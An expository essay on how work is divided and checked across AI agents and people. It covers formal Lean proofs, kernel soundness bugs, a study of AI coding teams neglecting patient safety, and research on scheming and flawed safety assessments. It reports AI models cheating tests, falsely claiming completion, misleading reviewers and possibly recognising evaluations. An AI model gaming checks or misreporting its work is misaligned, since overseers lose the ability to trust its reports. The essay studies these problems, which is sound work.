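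Axiom left more of the overall direction to people when it formalized the whole classification. Its staff directed the agents throughout, using a blueprint that arranges milestones and theorems in rings around the final result. When Walter's proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem failed, choosing a replacement required knowing how many further results each option would add to the project.

### Coordinating a crowd of people

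Human contributors face similar coordination problems, although they can argue about the plan more easily. In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao launched a project on equational laws, which are rules such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, where ◇ stands for any operation that combines two things. The goal was to determine, for every ordered pair of laws from a list of 4,694 short ones, whether every operation that obeys the first must also obey the second. There were 22,028,942 such questions. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than fifty contributors had answered all of them by April 2025.

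Noticing a missing part took no special insight, because the questions form a table in which each unanswered question is an empty cell. The classification had no such table, because mathematicians couldn't list in advance all the possible groups they would have to rule out.

In an earlier project, Tao posted lists of open tasks in a chat forum and tracked by hand who had claimed each one, which took a great deal of time. In the equational laws project, scripts prevented more than one person from claiming the same task, and they compiled and tested each submission while it was under review. Collaborators normally build trust by discussing one another's arguments, but this doesn't work well among fifty people who mostly don't know each other. Because Lean checked the proofs, the organisers could accept work from strangers.

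In slides also called *The Equational Theories Project*, Tao (2025) describes what had become the standard setup for such projects: a shared repository, an open forum for assigning tasks, and a readable blueprint that divides the theorem into small lemmas. But such a blueprint requires a known proof, and the contributors didn't have one for the equational laws. Instead, they made progress when somebody found an idea that settled many pairs at once. They could work without a detailed plan because each answer was useful by itself, whereas a missing lemma in a long proof can make all the others useless.

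The contributors proved 597,582 of the answers in Lean, or 2.7%. Ordinary programs derived the rest using rules such as "if law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C." Compiling all 22 million answers as separate Lean theorems would have taken too long. A mistake is unlikely because the rules are simple, but Lean did not check this step, which combines all the parts into the final result. The Fermat team's single build checked the corresponding step.

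### When each agent leaves the problem to others

In all these projects, a proof assistant rejects parts that don't fit. Without one, a team can produce something harmful even though each member does the assigned work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this by asking AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

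The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents knew about both goals but couldn't meet them together, so they had to decide how much of each to give up.

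In some runs a single agent wrote the whole program. In others, a manager agent divided it into eight modules and gave each one to a different coding agent. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated most set-ups about 30 times for each of five Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

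The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others when each would have dealt with it alone. They had an AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three were less common in teams. Across all the models, the average gap was 24 points, and it fell to 4 when the researchers compared runs that matched on all three.

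The coders had access to the shared files and could have run the complete program, but they tended to keep to their own modules. Users often want this, because an agent that changes things outside its task can cause damage. In these teams, however, it meant that no one was responsible for the safety of the whole program.

More review didn't reliably close the gap. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everyone, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system or to report concerns to the manager didn't work either. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models.

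In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work, and one coder became safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any module. This brought teams back to about the level of single agents. Appointing a lead without the specification helped with most models, but the results were uneven. The specification alone had a modest effect and hardly changed how often agents tested the program, so it probably worked by making the coders more cautious within their own modules.

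The comparison of similar runs can't prove that the lack of testing caused the gap, because those runs may have differed in other ways. The experiment with a safety lead is better evidence, since the researchers decided which teams had one, and those teams also tested more and caught more cases. But the explanation fitted a second task less well, in which agents built a news recommender meant to attract readers without spreading misinformation. The gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest. Testing, noticing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models might behave differently.

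Review by other agents helped with Fermat's Last Theorem but not with the sepsis program, because the Fermat reviewers had to answer a precise question about one statement, and Lean checked that the statements combined correctly. In the sepsis program, a module could do exactly what its coder had been asked for while the program as a whole sent sick patients home. Somebody had to run the complete program and be willing to change its parts.

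### Who has to see the whole structure?

For formal proofs, software can do most of the record-keeping, even if nobody has an overview of the whole proof. A dependency graph shows what is still open and what a correction might affect, and the kernel rejects parts that don't fit. If the classification had been kept in this form, the graph would have shown that Mason's unfinished cases were still open.

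Deciding how to divide the work is harder to hand over to AI agents. Chen and colleagues, who designed Prove2Me, expect people to keep choosing what to formalize, dividing it into milestones and judging whether the formal statements are right. The Fermat agents did much of the dividing themselves, but they followed a published account of Wiles's proof, as Axiom followed the group theorists. These projects show that AI agents can fill in and adjust a known plan, but they provide much less evidence about whether a team can divide a long argument nobody has made before.

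Somebody also has to know when to change the plan. The agent that questioned the "few days" estimate for a lemma had to know that Ribet's theorem was a major task elsewhere, but it didn't need to know how to prove it. Gorenstein had the same kind of knowledge when he listed the open cases of the classification, although he couldn't follow every paper. Such an overseer can work from exact statements, dependencies and rough estimates, and leave the individual steps to others.

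Finally, someone has to be responsible for testing the assembled result. For the Fermat proof, this meant recompiling all of it, and for the sepsis program it meant running it on patient records. Giving the job to one lead agent is risky because the others may stop looking for problems that the lead overlooks. In the sepsis experiment, the combined remedy worked well even at the tenth percentile of runs, so the leads don't seem to have failed often. But each lead was responsible for only eight modules, and it's unclear whether one could do the same for a system with thousands.

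## What does a computer-checked proof still leave to human judgement?

Nobody needs to read the 43 million lines of Lean behind the classification, because the kernel has checked every step and every interface. People still have to trust the final statement, the definitions it uses, the axioms, the kernel and the build, which turns thousands of files into one checked result. Recent Lean proofs have had problems with each of these.

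Xena reduces the problem to four questions, meant especially for Lean code written by AI:

1. Does the Lean statement mean the same as the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it really prove that statement, without extra assumptions?
4. Does it pass only because of a bug in the kernel?

Software can do most of the work on the last three, but the first requires someone who knows what the theorem is supposed to mean.

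### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The website of Lean shows a short proof that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. The definition and the theorem look roughly like this:

```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  1 < n ∧ ∀ k, 1 < k → k < n → ¬ k ∣ n

theorem exists_prime_factor (n : Nat) (h : 1 < n) :
  ∃ k, IsPrime k ∧ k ∣ n
```

According to the definition, n is prime if it is greater than 1 and no number strictly between 1 and n divides it. The theorem is that some prime k divides n. Suppose the author forgets the condition "1 < n" in the definition. No number lies strictly between 1 and 1, so 1 would count as prime. The theorem would then be trivial, because 1 divides every number and k = 1 would always work. Lean would accept that proof. A person who read the theorem but didn't check the definition would find nothing wrong, because the theorem's wording would be unchanged.

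Some mistakes in stating a theorem are harmless because they make the statement false, so it can't be proved. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude 0, which Lean counts as a natural number. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and no proof of it will compile. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are the dangerous ones, but even these can be discovered when somebody uses the same definition for a more demanding theorem. For example, if a definition counted 1 as prime, 6 would be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, so anyone who tried to prove that numbers have only one prime factorization would get stuck.

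The Lean statement of the classification is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and draws on more than 250,000 lines of code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, including those of the sporadic groups. According to the Xena post, its author had not, as of November, met anybody who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully. The post argues that the proof by Axiom's system was by far the strongest evidence that those definitions were right.

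A checked proof that every finite simple group is on the list is good evidence that no definition leaves out a group it should include. If the definition of the Monster accidentally described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not have a proof. But the proof would not reveal a definition that was too loose and let in extra groups, because every finite simple group would still be on the list.

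Lean code can also prove less than the paper it comes with. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees a paper with its Lean code could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

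### Hidden assumptions

Lean lets an author add any statement as an axiom, or skip a proof by writing "sorry". The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore advises authors to have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. The list should contain no axioms other than the three standard ones.

In 2025 Wang Jingting noticed that some proofs published with the AI model DeepSeek-Prover V2 were invalid. These proofs relied on a bug in an old version of Lean that could skip a proof without giving the usual warning. One contributor to the discussion opened by Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, recalls that the axiom list would have revealed the problem.

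The axiom list would also have exposed a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that became public in 2026. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how the company found it while testing an AI tool for reviewing code. Lean had two ways of computing the same operation on a piece of text, and they gave different answers for an extremely large input. This made it possible to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and Lean displayed its usual check marks beside the "proof". The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a partial fix about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days. Version 4.34.0-rc1 includes the patch.

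The false proof used a feature that runs compiled code and accepts the result, not a bug in the kernel. Anyone who accepts such a proof therefore has to trust the compiler as well. Lean records this as an extra axiom, but honest people sometimes use the same feature, so the axiom's presence doesn't prove that anything is wrong. When the company Harmonic used the feature in solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025, the Lean developer Kim Morrison went through the uses by hand before concluding that they were fine.

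### Proofs that few people can rebuild

The Xena post describes a request from Anthropic to look at the company's 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem. The writer's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anyone can repeat such a check in principle, but few people have the equipment.

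Small proofs can stop working too. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Xena's four questions to 26 Lean files published on a website that AI agents write. Although nobody had edited the files, two of them no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, and eight theorems in other files now depended on an axiom that the website had said they avoided. The repairs didn't change any theorem statements, so the mathematics had been right. Still, only one of the 25 sets of instructions for repeating the checks specified which version of Lean to use.

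### When the kernel is wrong

Lean's kernel itself failed in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of complicated definition. Other parts of Lean would normally have caught the mistake, but Kumar's proof bypassed them. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

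Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, a separately written kernel. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel ignored, but the copy used was a week old and contained an unrelated bug, which its developers had just fixed. The proof happened to trigger both bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the official code.

De Moura argues that independent kernels still work, because the false proof needed two different bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. The formulas for combining checkers assume that errors don't depend on who will check them. An AI system that tries thousands of proofs until one passes is in effect searching for errors that all the checkers miss, so two kernels may protect less against it than against a careless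 author.

Lawrence Paulson, who created a rival proof assistant called Isabelle, is more sceptical. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. He would rather have a kernel so small that there is little to get wrong, with complicated kinds of definition built outside it from a few basic rules. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This comes close to answering Paulson, although the mistakes were found in a deliberate search for bugs, not in a published proof.

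*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the four additional kernels that Lean included by October, along with a command to run them all. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close supervision, and proved that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. A fault in the compiler could still make con-leche work incorrectly, so Lean also includes a translation of it into another programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same fault. But de Moura warns that rechecking with external kernels doesn't yet scale to the largest projects. The classification is one of those projects, so extra checking is hardest for the kind of proof that people are least able to read.

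An honest author is unlikely to trigger these kernel bugs, because doing so takes unusual code that sends bad definitions directly to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from attempts that may be trying to mislead. For the second kind, Lean's developers recommend Comparator. A trustworthy person first writes the statement to prove. The tool then confirms that a submission proves the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel, according to Reservoir. Another kernel bug, which the developers fixed on 22 July, did not affect Comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

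### Is the written proof right as well?

If the statement is right, the axioms are standard and every kernel agrees, the formal theorem is proved, but the argument in the accompanying paper may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code compiled. Someone who had seen only the original argument and heard that Lean accepted "the proof" would have wrongly concluded that the original argument was correct.

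The computer-checked proof is likely to differ from the original argument, because the AI system keeps revising its code until the kernel accepts it, and nothing compares the result with the original. If the original argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by proving the theorem differently.

Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates from the paper with the closest results they could find in the Lean code.

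The first estimate concerns how smooth the input to an equation must be for us to control its solution. In the paper, controlling the first m derivatives of the solution requires m + 4 derivatives of the input. The Lean version requires m + 5, so it is a weaker result. The second estimate bounds the effect of pressure in an argument that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference between the solutions. The Lean bound also depends on a second measure and is proved differently, so neither version easily replaces the other.

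Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. The weaker first estimate was evidently enough to prove the theorem, and the paper's stronger one may also be right. A specialist could check its few lines of proof by hand. But a mathematician who uses the stronger estimate for another problem is relying on something Lean didn't check. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that such papers need the same refereeing as any others. For someone who needs only the estimate, it might be simpler to cite the Lean version.

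OpenAI describes its code as "Lean 4 formalizations of the results presented in" its papers. This seems true of the main theorem but not of these two estimates. Neither OpenAI nor Lean's developers appear to have replied publicly. The Lean community's guidance is about whether a proof establishes what its author claims, and it doesn't imply that Lean has checked the prose. So the disagreement is more about how readers understand "checked in Lean" than about Lean itself.

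The paper also argues that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can do in general. This rules out a method that works for every text, but it doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to translate. A human translator who finds an ambiguous sentence can often ask the author what it means.

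The same distinction applies to the classification, since Axiom's agents were also free to prove a result in their own way.

### Can people divide the reading that is left?

The crucial definitions take up 5,600 lines, about one in 7,700 of the classification's Lean code. They are easy to divide because a specialist in one sporadic group can check its definition without reading the other 25. If we split the lines into 56 parts of 100 and assume the same illustrative error rates as for the 500 articles, four independent readers per part would give a 97% chance that all the definitions are right. This would take 224 short readings, compared with 3,000 long ones for the original articles. A hundred lines of Lean may well be more or less error-prone than an article, so the calculation is useful only for showing the size of the saving.

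The familiar problems would remain on this smaller scale. All four readers might rely on the same faulty textbook, and somebody would still have to check that the top-level statement uses the definitions correctly and doesn't leave out a family of groups.

People could replace some of this reading with tests. The classification implies that each sporadic group differs in size from every other finite simple group. So if someone proved in Lean that the group defined as the Monster is simple and has the right number of members, a reader would have little reason to study the definition. Similarly, trying to prove in Lean that 1 isn't prime would expose the faulty definition of a prime number.

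Artificial Wasteland divided the reading among seven AI agents, each of which compared the website's claims about a group of files with the Lean statements and definitions. The agents found thirteen sentences that claimed more than the files proved, which were corrected after a second reading, and reported twenty more discrepancies for later. In most of those twenty, a file proved something exact about its own definition, while the page discussed what the definition was supposed to represent. Six kernels had accepted all 26 files, so only reading could have revealed these problems, and nobody measured how many the agents missed.

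Checking a definition takes different knowledge from checking a proof. To check the definition of the Monster, a mathematician has to know what the Monster is but not why the list of simple groups is complete. Even this can be hard for an outsider. Timothy Chow says in the discussion Rute opened that it is very hard for the average referee to make sure that a Lean theorem matches one in an ordinary preprint, even when the author is cooperative. Famous open problems are easier, because experts can agree on a formal statement before anyone offers a proof. Rute wants more of these agreed statements, which would also stop whoever writes a proof from choosing what counts as success.

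The part that people have to read can also be long. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions in Lean, beyond those already in its main library.

### Is it enough to know that a theorem is true?

Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in supporting science and civilization. By this standard, the Lean proof of the classification is a great improvement on the old one, even if nobody ever reads it.

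Many mathematicians want a proof to help them understand why a theorem is true, as well as to establish that it is. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston argued that the controversy over the computer proof of the four colour theorem came from this desire for understanding and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. On this view, a proof that nobody understands misses much of the point of mathematics, even if its conclusion is certain.

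OpenAI's October papers drew the same complaint. TheHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a commentator on social media who called most of them hard to read, even for experts. The commentator predicted that people would eventually understand the proofs, fix them if necessary and write enlightening versions, but that this would take time. Seven mathematicians and Lean developers raised a related worry in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They are generally optimistic about AI but fear that a hurried attempt to formalize everything would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources.

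An overseer may not share these aims. A regulator who wants to know whether a signal in a power grid can arrive late needs a reliable answer but not an elegant explanation. Someone still has to choose the right statement to prove and recognise a bad definition, though, and people usually learn to do that by working through proofs. When Walter's argument failed, Axiom could consult Lyons and Solomon, who had spent decades on the classification. If AI systems write the next proof of this size and nobody studies it, few people may be left who can judge even its definitions.

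## Do the lessons hold for work that is not a proof?

The mathematicians who checked the classification worked under unusually good conditions. Each part had an exact statement, correct parts that fitted together made a correct whole, the authors wanted to be right, and no one was harmed while a gap remained open. Most work that people want to hand over to AI systems lacks at least one of these advantages.

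Research on the safety of AI systems may lack all four. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of this research. The agents and their human colleagues study the next generation of agents and produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the new agents aren't scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it, but argue that the assessment could still be disastrously wrong, even if people had reviewed all the research behind it.

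### Judgement in place of proof

In this argument, research tasks lie on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has a clear test of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as they usually do about a proof. Fuzzy tasks have no such test, though some are still easy to supervise, since nearly anyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, to carry light waves.

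Adding checkers makes this kind of error worse. If 101 independent checkers are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

Safety research has many fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely measure what matters most. A developer can't give a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm just to see what happens. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply for the real system. Even work that looks like plain programming involves judgement. An agent that automates the search for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test scenario and how to interpret what the tested system did.

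In a proof, two checkers who disagree can usually divide the disputed step until the answer is clear. People may still disagree about a judgement however finely they divide it, as Ought's raters did over single steps of an argument about a film review. But some other kinds of work are easier to check by sampling than a proof is, because their conclusions can survive several errors.

### Five studies with one flaw

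Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI system has a hidden goal, and researchers run five studies to look for one. A system without a hidden goal passes every study, and a system with one passes any single study 30% of the time. If the studies are independent, a system with a hidden goal passes all five only about one time in 400.

Now suppose all five studies assume the system can't tell when someone is testing it. If the system has a hidden goal, there is a 20% chance that it can tell, and then it passes all five studies. If it can't tell, it passes each study 12.5% of the time. Its pass rate for a single study is still 30%, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3.

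| Evidence, all of it reassuring | Chance of a hidden goal |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One study | 3.2% |
| Five studies, if independent | 0.03% |
| Five studies that share the assumption | 2.2% |
| A hundred studies that share the assumption | 2.2% |
| Five that share it and one that doesn't | 0.7% |

Treating the five studies as independent understates the risk by a factor of about 80. The last row adds a hypothetical sixth study with the same 30% error rate, but whose errors are unrelated to those of the other five. Adding this study reduces the risk far more than adding 95 more studies like the first five.

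Bowkis and colleagues call this an aggregation-level failure, as opposed to an output-level failure, in which a single piece of research is wrong. They say errors can be shared because the agents have the same training, the human reviewers have the same biases, and the studies use the same methods and concepts. Comparing the studies two at a time may not reveal the problem. If someone tosses two coins, any two of the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent of each other, but together those two determine the third. Shared errors can also appear suddenly. If a new system learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will become unreliable at once.

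One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely" in the models the report covers. Four arguments support this claim. They concern earlier models, deliberately adversarial training processes, the training of the current models, and an assessment of the models themselves. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion is reasonable to the extent that the arguments can fail independently. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. That would weaken the assessment of the current models, and perhaps also the evidence from evaluating earlier ones.

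Another of the eight claims is that the threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that it misses no important way of causing harm. Gorenstein could define component and noncomponent type so that no group fell between them. Nobody has a definition that divides up all the ways an AI system might cause harm, so this claim rests on judgement too.

### An author trained to win approval

Group theorists made mistakes, but they had no reason to make mistakes that referees would miss. An AI system trained on human approval may drift towards such mistakes without any intention to deceive. Suppose reviewers can notice 95 of every 100 errors a system makes. Training discourages only those 95. If it removes nine tenths of them, 9.5 remain along with the five that nobody notices, so the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 5% to about a third.

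The work is now much better, and reviewers find only a tenth as many errors. But the share of errors that are hidden has risen from 5% to about a third, so anyone who judges the system by the errors reviewers catch will overestimate its quality. The training adds no hidden errors in this example, but it could if the system learned to replace an obvious failure with a plausible account of success.

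Human researchers want approval too, but they don't go through long training runs that adjust them towards whatever reviewers accept. Bowkis and colleagues list this pressure as one of five reasons why AI agents' research errors may be harder to find than those of human researchers. Another is that the errors may be unlike any a person would make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the system being tested, and a human reviewer might not think to check the file name. The other reasons are that AI agents' errors are more alike than people's, that agents produce far more research than people can review carefully, and that some of their arguments may be impossible for people to follow.

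The evidence so far consists mostly of failures that people caught. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. The researchers could easily recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. We therefore know that systems sometimes present failure as success, but not how often they do so when nobody knows the right answer.

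### When an error cannot wait

The quasithin gap stayed open for more than twenty years and did no damage. Physicists also had time to correct their belief in the aether, which Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 eventually forced them to give up. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this kind of correction works best where people can easily test ideas. In safety research, the first clear evidence that an assessment was too optimistic might be harm caused by a system that people approved because of it. By then, a misaligned system might also have helped to assess its successor.

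Competition shortens the time available for checking. In the economic model of Catalini and colleagues, some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive for people to verify. A company that deploys unverified systems for these tasks keeps the profit, while others bear much of the risk. The model also implies that the supply of checkers will shrink, because people become experts partly by doing the routine work that AI now does. Over twenty years, that could make gaps harder to find.

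In other deployments, a company can withdraw a faulty program or release a new system to a few users first. Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately in its report. Where harm is small and reversible, use can expose errors much as it did in mathematics. The time limit matters most when the first serious error could be impossible to recover from.

### Why the Institute doubts the existing methods

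If people can't reliably judge how well a task was done, developers can't train a system to do it well just by rewarding work that people approve of. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives. The first is to train the system on a similar task with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. For example, a system trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also be good at designing new ones. But to find out whether the skill had carried over, someone would have to judge the new tests, which people can't reliably do.

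The second alternative is scalable oversight, including debate and iterated amplification. These methods break a question into smaller ones, but some of those still need judgement. One might be how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model is to a much larger system. Existing methods assume that one person can answer each such question correctly, but experts may well disagree, and a wrong answer could undermine every assessment that cites the experiment. The methods also lack a good way to combine probabilities when their errors are related.

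Having an agent pick out the few papers that matter most makes the evidence easier to combine, but people then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead that agents could condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would see only these studies, and their score would depend on how well it could predict the conclusions of the rest of the research. Bowkis and colleagues also propose planting errors in a collection of papers and measuring which errors reviewers miss.

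The paper doesn't estimate how likely a disastrous assessment is. Its case is strongest on aggregation, because shared errors add up in the same way whoever does the research. The extent to which training on approval hides errors is an open empirical question, and it probably differs a great deal between tasks.

### Where dividing the work still helps

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about the large part of safety research that is experimental, because it resembles ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues themselves accept that dividing a task is useful whenever people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, even if every part still needs some judgement.

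Dividing a task mainly helps with the first difference, because a narrow question leaves less room for disagreement. It also saves time, since many people can work at once. But it doesn't solve the problem of combining the answers, and an author that seeks approval can also go wrong when dividing the task. If the system that did the work also divides it, an error may end up in a case that nobody is assigned to check.

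Some safety problems have public tests that take much of the judgement away from the reviewer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten such problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The agents invented training methods, tried them on small models and received scores from a separate evaluator. For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved on the untrained model in a test that the agents had never seen. Experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best methods beat the best human idea in every case, after about six hours on average. (The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.)

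The other three differences still mattered. The evaluator rejected a method for damaging a model's general abilities only if a score fell by more than chance could explain. All ten selected models scored lower on a test of following instructions, but each drop was small enough to pass. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten independent scores would all fall about once in a thousand times. The ten results weren't fully independent, because they used the same questions and some of the same models, but together they suggest a real loss of ability that no single check would have blocked. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check could rule out only a collapse.

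A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to try for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer of its proposal. None of the 39 became a reported result. The agents and the model that confirmed the cheating were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed cheating that this model cannot recognize. Each experiment took about half an hour, and Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on problems that appear only after an AI system has been working for days.

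### Many cheap checkers

An AI researcher in that study cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human, so a developer could afford dozens of AI checkers for each part. They could also finish in hours, which helps when a decision is urgent. But they wouldn't correct a misjudgement or blind spot that they all share.

Training an author to satisfy AI checkers makes the problem worse, because it gradually removes the errors that the checkers notice. More copies of the same checkers will miss most of the errors that remain.

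A more useful way to check work is to run it on test cases. *Verus-SpecGym* tests whether AI models can turn programming problems into exact specifications of what a correct program must do. It runs the specifications on real test cases, including tricky ones that programmers wrote to break one another's solutions. An AI judge that assessed the specifications missed 26% of the failures these tests found.

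### Turning software into theorems

Checkers can avoid most questions of judgement if somebody can state exactly what matters. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that this can work on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The theorems came from existing fuzz tests, short programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain the method:

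1. A compiler combines a library and its fuzz test into one program, with extra checks that turn hidden memory errors into crashes.
2. Software combines this program with formal models of a processor and of Linux to generate a theorem. It states that the program will end normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. Claude writes a proof in the proof assistant Rocq, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
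4. If Claude finds a bug, it repairs the library and proves a new theorem about the repaired version. The developers penalise and audit these repairs, so that Claude can't succeed by rewriting the program until it does nothing.

The project covered 239 fuzz tests and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. Experts needed about twenty person-years to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system.

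This approach deals well with all four differences for the properties stated in the theorem, but the result is only as useful as those properties. Whether a program crashes isn't a matter of opinion. The kernel checks that the steps combine correctly, and an author's persuasiveness can't affect that check. The proof can also be ready before anyone uses the software.

Lim and colleagues illustrate the limits with an invented library for reading data. Its fuzz test opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it, and a proof can correctly show that this never crashes. A user might instead open a 64-byte stream and try to read 40 bytes twice. The second read should stop after the remaining 24 bytes, but a bug makes it read another 16 from memory that doesn't belong to the stream.

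They also examined 29 of the real libraries. On average, the fuzz tests used 22.1% of a library's functions. Lim and colleagues wrote broader tests that make calls in any order the library's rules allow, and these covered 89.3%. Running the broader tests has exposed new bugs, but nobody has yet proved that the libraries pass them. That proof is harder because each call can depend on everything that happened before it.

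A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing, for example by sending the same payment twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs break implicit rules about how software should behave and rarely set off automated alarms. If somebody writes the rule down, a proof can cover it. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that the developers of a payment network proved in Rocq that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fee. The theorem concerns a model of the design, so someone must also check that the real code behaves like the model.

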